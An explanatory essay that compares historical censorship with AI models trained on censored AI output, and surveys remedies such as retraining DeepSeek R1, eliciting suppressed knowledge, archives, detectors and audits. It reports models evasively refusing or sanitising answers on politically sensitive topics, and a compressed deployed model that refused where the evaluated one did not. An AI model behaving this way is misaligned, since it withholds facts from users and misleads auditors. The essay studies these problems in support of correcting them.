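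Examination candidates often worked as local teachers, so fewer candidates could mean less schooling for everyone else. Koyama and Xue tested this using 1982 census data on people aged 80 or over, who were born in the last decades of the dynasty. They estimate that literacy was between 2.25 and 4 percentage points lower in affected prefectures. They also describe this as a 69 percent higher chance of being illiterate, which is hard to reconcile with the first estimate. If both figures were right, no more than about 6 percent of these people in unaffected prefectures would have been illiterate, which is far too low for Chinese people born before 1903.

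Affected prefectures also had more people working in farming until the 1990s, after which the difference faded. Many other events over two centuries could have caused the differences between these areas. People who live to 80 are also an unusual group, although the researchers tried to correct for that.

Koyama and Xue later replaced this working paper with one about social ties, *Autocratic Rule and Social Capital* (Xue and Koyama 2017). They found that persecution reduced the number of local charities by 38 percent in each subsequent decade, and they also link it to lower trust and less political engagement in the long run. None of these effects required people to believe what the emperor wanted, and their great-grandchildren might have had fewer teachers even if they rejected the official view.

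### How Soviet genetics survived Lysenko

The Lysenko affair more closely resembles training AI models on censored AI outputs, because an official doctrine entered textbooks and then influenced the research that went into later textbooks. Trofim Lysenko was a Soviet agronomist who rejected genes as the basis of heredity. He claimed that plants could pass on traits they acquired from changes in their environment, and he promised quick improvements in harvests, which appealed to a government facing food shortages.

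Trofim Lysenko became president of the Soviet agricultural academy in 1938. Two years later the secret police arrested Nikolai Vavilov, the country's leading plant geneticist, and Lysenko took over his post as head of the Institute of Genetics. Vavilov died in prison in 1943.

In August 1948 Lysenko told a meeting of the agricultural academy that the Communist Party's Central Committee had approved his report. Stalin had edited the report. The government then closed genetics laboratories, removed geneticists from their posts and replaced university courses and textbooks. Lysenko's supporters gained control of appointments, degrees and journals. They could train students in Lysenko's doctrine, publish those students' experiments as evidence for it and promote the students who agreed.

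The state protected this feedback loop. After Stalin died in 1953, scientists criticised Lysenko more openly, and about 300 of them signed a letter against him in 1955, but Nikita Khrushchev, the next Soviet leader, continued to support him. Some geneticists found shelter in institutes run by physicists, whom the government needed for nuclear weapons, and others worked at a new institute in Novosibirsk. After Khrushchev fell from power in October 1964, Lysenko lost his institute within months, and genetics returned openly to schools and universities.

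The recovery of Soviet genetics depended on people and material that censorship had not shaped. Geneticists who had trained before 1948 were still alive and could teach. Biologists abroad had continued to publish and had worked out the structure of DNA. Vavilov's seed collection had survived the siege of Leningrad. Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist, wrote a history of the affair that circulated in typescript before an American press published it in 1969.

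The doctrine lost its dominance quickly once its political protection ended, so it was not locked in. The damage to skills lasted longer. Soviet universities had trained most biologists without proper genetics for 16 years, during one of the most productive periods in genetics, and some of those biologists kept working after 1964. If the ban had lasted until nobody remembered the older science, the country would have had to relearn it from abroad.

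### When people knew more than they said

A source outside the censor's control does not always have the effect that Channel N had in Peru. Most people in communist East Germany could receive West German television, but hills and distance kept the signal from much of the area around Dresden. *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) used this geographic difference to compare people with and without access, based on opinion surveys that the East German authorities had kept secret.

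East Germans who watched West German television were more satisfied with life in East Germany and with its government. Kern and Hainmueller explain that most viewers watched for entertainment, which made life under the regime more bearable. Similarly, some students in Beijing ignored foreign news after Chen and Yang gave them free access to it.

The comparison relies heavily on one region, and people around Dresden may have differed in other ways. Respondents may also have hidden their real opinions, even in anonymous surveys, but this alone would produce the result only if viewers hid their discontent more than non-viewers did. Kern (2011), a later study of the 1989 protests, found no evidence that they spread faster where people could watch West German television.

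The economist Timur Kuran explains how a government can look secure when much of the population privately opposes it. He calls misstating one's wishes under social pressure "preference falsification". In *Now Out of Never* (1991), he applied the idea to the 1989 revolutions that ended communist rule in Eastern Europe. Each person dislikes the government to a different degree and will protest only when enough others already are.

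For example, imagine ten people who all oppose the government. One will protest alone. Two will join when two others are protesting, and the remaining seven will join when three, four, five, six, seven, eight and nine others are, respectively. Only the first person protests, because nobody is willing to be second. If one of the two people waiting for two others becomes slightly braver and needs only one, that person joins, which brings in a third, then a fourth, and eventually all ten. Public support for the government disappears, even though hardly anyone's opinion has changed.

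Kuran cites a survey of East Germans taken about four months after the Berlin Wall fell, in which only about 5 percent said that a year earlier they had expected a peaceful revolution. This fits his account but supports it only weakly, because many other kinds of sudden change would also surprise people. Nobody can observe these thresholds in advance, so the theory is better at explaining such events afterwards than at predicting them.

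Kuran's account is a reason not to infer belief from public silence. A survey, a newspaper archive or a collection of web pages from East Germany in 1988 would have made the official view seem more popular than it was. In his book *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), Kuran also argues that if people hide an opinion for long enough, their children may never hear the arguments for it, and eventually nobody thinks of it. Dissent can then no longer return suddenly, because nobody privately holds it.

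### Comparing these cases with the AI loop

These studies concern people, books and institutions. None of them tested a language model, so they apply to AI training only by analogy. They can help researchers decide where to look for dangers, but not estimate them.

Three generations take 210 years in Blasutto and de la Croix's model, but three generations of AI models would take only three years if a company trained a new one every year. A tipping point like the Italian one would therefore arrive much sooner, but only if common accounts also gained quality or attracted more writers because they were common, which nobody has shown for AI text. Errors can also be corrected faster. Germans who had attended Nazi schools kept their beliefs into old age, while a company can replace a faulty model for all its users within months.

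*Number of independent sources.* In Besley and Prat's model, five newspapers with one owner offer little protection. Similarly, a thousand chatbots built on one open-weight model may all leave out the same event, and in China every public chatbot must meet the same political rules. The cost of silencing a source also depends on how many people want the story. A company that answers questions about Tiananmen Square honestly might attract some customers, but hardly anyone will choose a chatbot because it knows about one county's land protest. If *a* is close to zero in the formula, silencing all the sources costs almost nothing, however many there are.

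The comparison fails where a government gives orders instead of paying, as in China. Having more companies to control does not make censorship more expensive in the same way, but it may make orders harder to enforce, as it did for the Church in a divided Italy. Blasutto and de la Croix suggest that the Church had to limit its demands there to avoid antagonising the separate states.

Soviet geneticists could go back to foreign journals, and developers can go back to web pages from before chatbots. Digital copies are cheap to make, and many are stored outside the country that wants to remove them. But an archive can preserve only what someone collected in time. If censors delete a local post an hour after it appears, a crawler that arrives the next day will miss it. Researchers also cannot always tell whether a gap in the Inquisition's records means that nothing happened or that the evidence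 is gone.

East Germans in 1988 knew from their own experience that they were unhappy. A model with suppressed information also contains more than it states, but it does not fear punishment or wait for others to speak first. Kuran's theory of preference falsification therefore gives no reason to expect the information to surface by itself. Someone has to retrain the model or question it in the right way.

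While witnesses are alive and willing to write, they can still correct the gaps that form when models are trained on censored AI outputs. Someone who was 20 in Beijing in June 1989 was 57 in June 2026. For a small protest, the only witnesses may be a few hundred villagers, and their children might ask a chatbot about it instead of them.

Earlier censors often announced what they were doing. The Inquisition delivered its sentences in public ceremonies, and Soviet biologists in 1948 knew which science the Party had banned. The Church printed its list of banned books, the Index, which Thomas James, the first librarian of the Bodleian Library in Oxford, used as a guide to books worth collecting. Readers may similarly suspect censorship when a chatbot refuses to answer, but neither they nor developers have a list of the events that fluent answers leave out.

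## Ways to restore suppressed information

In early 2025 the American search company Perplexity listed subjects that DeepSeek's R1 would not discuss honestly, then retrained the model to discuss them. Developers can also try to break the feedback loop by changing the training data or building a wider variety of models, and outsiders can check what the models leave out.

### Retraining R1

The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that Perplexity identified about 300 censored subjects, gathered questions and factual answers on them, and built a multilingual system for detecting censorship. The system collected 40,000 user prompts, which Perplexity used to retrain R1 into an open-weight model named R1-1776. Perplexity's *R1 1776*, the page that accompanies the model, describes testing it on more than 1,000 examples in several languages, with people and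 language models judging whether the answers were evasive or sanitised. Perplexity also found that the model matched R1 on maths and reasoning.

The retraining removed the obvious censorship. Naseh and colleagues asked R1-1776 the 10,030 questions that R1 had censored and got no refusals or stock answers.

R1-1776's accuracy was less impressive. The researchers got R1 to answer 600 of the questions, then had two other models judge whether R1's or R1-1776's answer to each was more accurate. GPT-4.1 chose R1-1776's answer 42 percent of the time and OpenAI's o3 chose it 37.5 percent of the time. Equal accuracy would have produced a figure of about half. These comparisons do not show how many of R1-1776's answers contained errors.

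One R1-1776 answer described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a 2008 manifesto for constitutional democracy. According to GPT-4.1, however, his activism began in the late 1970s, and he signed the charter but did not write it. If someone posts an error like this online, it can enter training data just as a censored answer can.

Retraining is also expensive. R1 has 671 billion parameters, and Naseh and colleagues say that retraining a model of this size is beyond a university's resources.

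The correction can also fail after the retraining is finished. Companies often compress a model by storing each parameter with fewer bits, which makes it cheaper to run. Rager, Wendler and colleagues tested a smaller, 70-billion-parameter version of R1-1776 in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025). The compressed model refused to discuss ten groups of subjects sensitive in China, while the uncompressed model refused none. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the live service had been running the compressed version, although the company had evaluated the uncompressed one. Perplexity had fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

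### Why retraining cannot supply missing facts

Retraining can restore suppressed information because it changes how a model responds without erasing most of what it has learned. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) found that one Qwen model stated 26 percent of the facts they were looking for on censored subjects. After training on honest answers about unrelated subjects, it stated 73 percent. The training data contained none of those facts, so the model must already have learned them.

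Retraining a model to answer political questions cannot restore facts it never learned. If the model never learned about a county protest, the retraining may lead it to invent one. Developers can add missing facts to the retraining examples, but only if they know them. Perplexity's list could not include an event that nobody at the company had heard of.

Corrections may also have little effect beyond the examples used to make them. In *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters*, Sanchez (2026) trained small add-ons for three Qwen models to favour true statements over state-approved ones. The add-ons corrected all 15 facts used in training. On 16 other facts, the models favoured the true statement in 11 to 39 percent of cases, compared with about 6.5 percent without an add-on. The test was small, and it measured which statement a model rated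 as more likely, not which one it would write. It also could not show whether the uncorrected facts were missing from the models or still suppressed.

A model that has learned the facts may still state them incorrectly after its censorship is removed. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, removed political censorship from four models. Three never substituted a different event for the one in the question. The fourth, Qwen3-8B, named the wrong event in 39 percent of its answers, for example confusing Tiananmen Square with Pearl Harbor, and gave the wrong date in another 20 percent. Frank suggests that in this model, the censorship was entangled with knowledge of the events.

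Research on keeping dangerous knowledge out of models gives some idea of how hard it is to restore missing information. O'Brien and colleagues pretrained models without text related to biological weapons, and these models resisted attempts to teach them the subject with up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found that actively suppressing a subject during pretraining can make the gap even harder to fill. With a one-billion-parameter model, they needed over 20 times as much medical text to undo suppression as to undo filtering alone.

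Both methods are meant to prevent misuse, but a government could require them for political subjects. Restoring knowledge of a single event would be easier than the figures imply, because a field such as medicine contains far more to learn than the history of one protest. Still, the figures suggest that a model censored during pretraining would be much harder to correct than R1 was.

### Training for consistency

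Perplexity trained its model on particular censored subjects. Another approach is to train a model to treat comparable political subjects alike. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, May 2026) tested this on Qwen3-14B with about 1,000 prompts on American politics.

For half of the prompts, another model wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. A judge model then placed Qwen's answer between them on a scale from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 received the highest reward. The researchers multiplied this reward by a helpfulness score, so an evasive answer got little reward even if its tone was balanced. They rewarded answers to the other prompts only for helpfulness.

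They then tested the model on matched requests, such as criticising socialism and criticising capitalism:

| Model | Consistency of tone and framing | Consistency of help |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, the best of the other models | 47.4% | 87.6% |

The judge in this test was GPT-5.5, which was not used in the training. The retrained model also improved from 82 to 98 percent on a separate test of even-handedness that Anthropic researchers designed. But all the matched subjects came from American or Western politics, and each conversation had only one question and one answer.

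Phan and colleagues expect the method to work in other political systems, but they did not test it on state censorship. Someone could do so with questions like Frank's, which paired Tiananmen Square with the 1970 shootings at Kent State University, where American soldiers killed four students. The Chinese models he tested gave neutral accounts of the American events, so a reward for consistency would penalise them for giving an official account of the Chinese ones.

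However, a model could treat both cases alike and still be inaccurate, for example by leaving out the deaths in each. Rewarding the midpoint between two accounts also makes little sense when one of them denies that the event happened.

### Archives and other outside data

Missing information has to come from documents, and some people have saved documents that censors removed. China Digital Times, an independent news organisation founded in 2003, republishes articles deleted from the Chinese internet. Naseh and colleagues collected 1,965 of these articles, with their dates, original web addresses and subject labels.

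That is a tiny number compared with the billions of pages in a web crawl, but a few documents can matter a great deal for an obscure event. Suppose a corpus contains 50 accurate documents about a protest and 300 censored AI documents. The developer could sample the AI documents less often, then add 20 archived posts and sample those more often.

| Training set | Censored share of the text on the protest |
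|---|---|
| All documents count equally | 86% |
| Each AI document counts as a tenth of a document | 38% |
| The same, plus 20 archived posts that each count five times | 17% |

These numbers are hypothetical. Repeating a post five times adds emphasis but no new evidence, and if the post is wrong, the model trains on the error five times. An archive also reflects its editors' interests.

Weighting by origin works only if the developer can tell where a text came from. The web address is often not enough, because most of the state-coordinated text that Waight and colleagues traced was not on known government or news sites.

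Web crawls from before late 2022 contain very little AI text, and developers can reuse them cheaply. But they lack whatever Chinese censors deleted before a crawler arrived, and they don't cover later events, such as a protest in 2025.

Sources in other languages are less likely to have passed through the same censors. They help most with events that foreign journalists or exiles have covered, which excludes many local disputes. Even when a model has learned the facts from English sources, it may not state them in Chinese. Frank found that GLM-Z1 answered all 32 of his sensitive questions in English, including provocative ones about Tiananmen Square, but refused to discuss Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong in Chinese. Its developers would also have to correct its behaviour in Chinese.

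Giving a model the missing information in a document can also help, without retraining. Naseh and colleagues gave R1 English translations of the deleted articles and asked it to summarise or translate them. They saw no censorship, even though R1 censored its answers to direct questions about similar subjects. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained could also use the missing information when it was in the prompt. A chatbot connected to an archive could therefore report facts that its model had never learned. This would be much cheaper than retraining, but it would depend on the search finding the right document and on the chatbot's provider allowing access to it.

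### Labels and detectors

Labels on AI-written text would make it easier to weight documents by origin. China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, in effect since 1 September 2025, require visible notices on many kinds of AI content, and hidden labels in a file's metadata that include the provider's name or code. Online platforms must check for these hidden labels and mark posts that contain AI material. Users can request a copy without the visible notice if they accept responsibility for labelling it.

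A notice shows that a machine wrote the text, but not whether anyone censored it. The provider's code could be more useful, because it would identify the company whose model wrote the text and therefore the political rules that applied. But the code is stored in the file, so it is usually lost when someone copies a paragraph from a chatbot into a blog post.

Removing all AI text could increase the official account's share. Suppose people have written 40 official documents about an event and 10 accurate ones, and chatbots have written 30 of each. Accurate documents make up 36 percent of the total, but that falls to 20 percent if the developer discards everything AI wrote.

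Detectors look for unlabeled AI text. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that scores a whole collection of documents by comparing it with human writing from before chatbots. It measures the range of vocabulary, the frequency of rare phrases, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. A collection gets a high score if its combination of results would be unusual for human writing.

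The evidence for SynthSentry is limited. In one test, its score closely tracked the share of artificial text in small English collections, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 is a perfect match). But vocabulary alone reached 0.97, and the researchers had written the "AI" text by hand, using repetitive sentences. They also tested the program on text from four small models, with only 12 human and 12 AI documents for each. It scored an AI document higher than a human one 81 to 97 percent of the time, depending on the model.

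Running the three language models is also slow. Checking a billion tokens on one processor core took the equivalent of five to ten months, though the researchers had not tried faster hardware. A preliminary check that sent only borderline text to the three models cut the computation by about 62 percent.

Deleting suspicious text can also remove facts. When Myakala and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring three quarters of a small test collection, they lost two or three of the eight documents containing the facts they wanted a model to learn. SynthSentry also assumes nobody is trying to evade it, which may not hold for political text.

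### A wider variety of models

If several models learn from one another's output, one may supply what another has lost. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (December 2025), Hodel and West tested whether this slows the decline caused by repeated training on AI text. They divided a set of Wikipedia articles equally among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. In each of ten rounds, they pooled and shuffled the text the copies had written, then divided it among them again for the next round of training.

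The single model did best at first because it trained on all the articles, but its predictions of real Wikipedia text then quickly got worse. Each of the 16 models started badly, with only a sixteenth of the data, and improved over time. The group of four models had the best average over the ten rounds. With models almost three times as large, the best number of models after ten rounds rose from 4 to 16. Replacing a tenth of the AI text with human text in each round narrowed the differences but hardly changed the best number.

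The models were tiny by current standards, with 124 to 355 million parameters, and the researchers measured only how well the models predicted text, not whether they retained particular facts. The experiment also didn't involve censorship. If sixteen models all had to omit the same protest, none of them could supply the missing information to the others.

Hodel and West measure diversity as an effective number of models:

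effective number = e^(−Σ *w* ln *w*)

Here *w* is each model's share of the total. Four models with equal shares count as four. If one has 85 percent and the others have 5 percent each, the effective number is only 1.8. Similarly, three minor chatbots would add little variety to the web if most people copied answers from a fourth.

The formula treats every model as fully distinct, but many share training data or base parameters. Suppose each of five models has a 50 percent chance of lacking an account. If the gaps are independent, all five will lack it about 3 percent of the time. If all five inherited their knowledge of the subject from the same base model, they will all lack it 50 percent of the time.

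Shared parameters matter less for suppressed information. R1-1776 started with R1's parameters, yet it answered all the questions that R1 had censored. But two companies can train separate models on the same web crawl and produce the same gap. Models should therefore count as independent on a subject only if they learned about it from different sources and their developers decided separately how to answer. Auditors could look for shared gaps by asking many models about the same list of facts and checking whether they omit the same ones more often than by chance.

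Hodel and West suggest monitoring how similar models are to one another and subsidising specialised models that use less common data or serve minority communities. These may perform worse at first, as the 16 small models did, so a company is unlikely to pay for them unless it has another reason to.

### Audits, disclosure and citations

An audit can show whether any of these measures worked, but counting refusals can be badly misleading. Frank asked several generations of Qwen models 16 sensitive questions in Chinese. Another model rated each answer from 1 (neutral information) to 5 (pure official messaging).

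| Model | Released | Refusals | Average rating of the other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 6% | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 25% | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0% | 5.00 |

An auditor who looked only at refusals would have concluded that the newest model was the least censored. Frank found that AI judges reported political evasion two to three times as often as people did, so the ratings are approximate. Human reviewers are more reliable for this work but cost more.

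Small audits can also get the direction of bias wrong. In a test with eight questions about China and eight matched questions about Western countries, Baidu's Ernie appeared to censor the Western subjects 50 percentage points more often. With 32 questions of each kind, it censored the Chinese subjects 74 points more often.

The version of the model also matters, because auditors who tested only the uncompressed model would have missed the censorship in Perplexity's service. Naseh and colleagues found a similar difference with Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which clearly refused only 13 of their 10,030 questions when they ran it themselves but was much more restrictive on the company's website. Auditors should therefore test both the service and the downloadable model in each major language, and repeat the audit whenever the company releases or compresses a new version.

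Most audits use subjects already famous for being censored. Auditors could find less familiar ones by sampling events at random from an archive of deleted posts and checking whether models state the main facts about them. This would still miss any event that left no record.

Disclosing training data would help researchers find the cause of a gap. Hodel and West consider transparency about data and training methods the most feasible first step. To trace censored output, researchers would need to know the dates, languages and origins of the documents, which models wrote the synthetic data, and what the developer filtered out. Companies have reasons to resist. Rager and colleagues point out that training data is a commercial advantage and that revealing it can have legal consequences. Giving auditors confidential access could ease both concerns, but the public would then have to trust the auditors.

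Adding citations takes less work and helps with individual answers. If a chatbot links each claim to a source, readers can check the claims, and a developer who later collects the answer can trace them. But the source list can be as selective as the answer, and readers may ignore the links, as most students in Chen and Yang's study at first ignored foreign news.

### The objection that correction is also a choice of narrative

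Whoever corrects a model also decides what counts as correct. Perplexity, an American company, chose the 300 subjects and the factual answers, and named its model after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. Casademunt and colleagues took their list of true facts from an OpenAI model and checked it with a Google model. A Chinese official could reasonably object to American companies setting the standard. Phan and colleagues train on pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning answers, and acknowledge that if these are lopsided, the model will learn a lopsided idea of balance.

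A correction can add evidence without deciding what readers must conclude. If a developer adds a deleted witness report to a corpus, the government's statement remains. A chatbot can give the official death toll alongside other estimates, with the source of each. Censorship prevents this comparison by removing one side. Some claims, such as whether Qin Yongmin was a student leader in 1989, can also be checked regardless of the corrector's politics.

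This defence is stronger for archives and citations than for retraining, because a company that retrains a model chooses the answers it wants. Open weights help because critics can ask the old and new models the same questions and publish the differences. Companies could also publish their retraining examples and invite reviewers who disagree with them politically.

Phan and colleagues suggest that developers could instead aim for the policy preferences of a citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group of people who deliberate before making recommendations. This could make decisions about contested values more legitimate than relying on a company's own judgement. But it would not establish what happened at a protest, and members who grew up with censored news might never have heard of it. They would need to see the deleted records before judging what a model should say about them.
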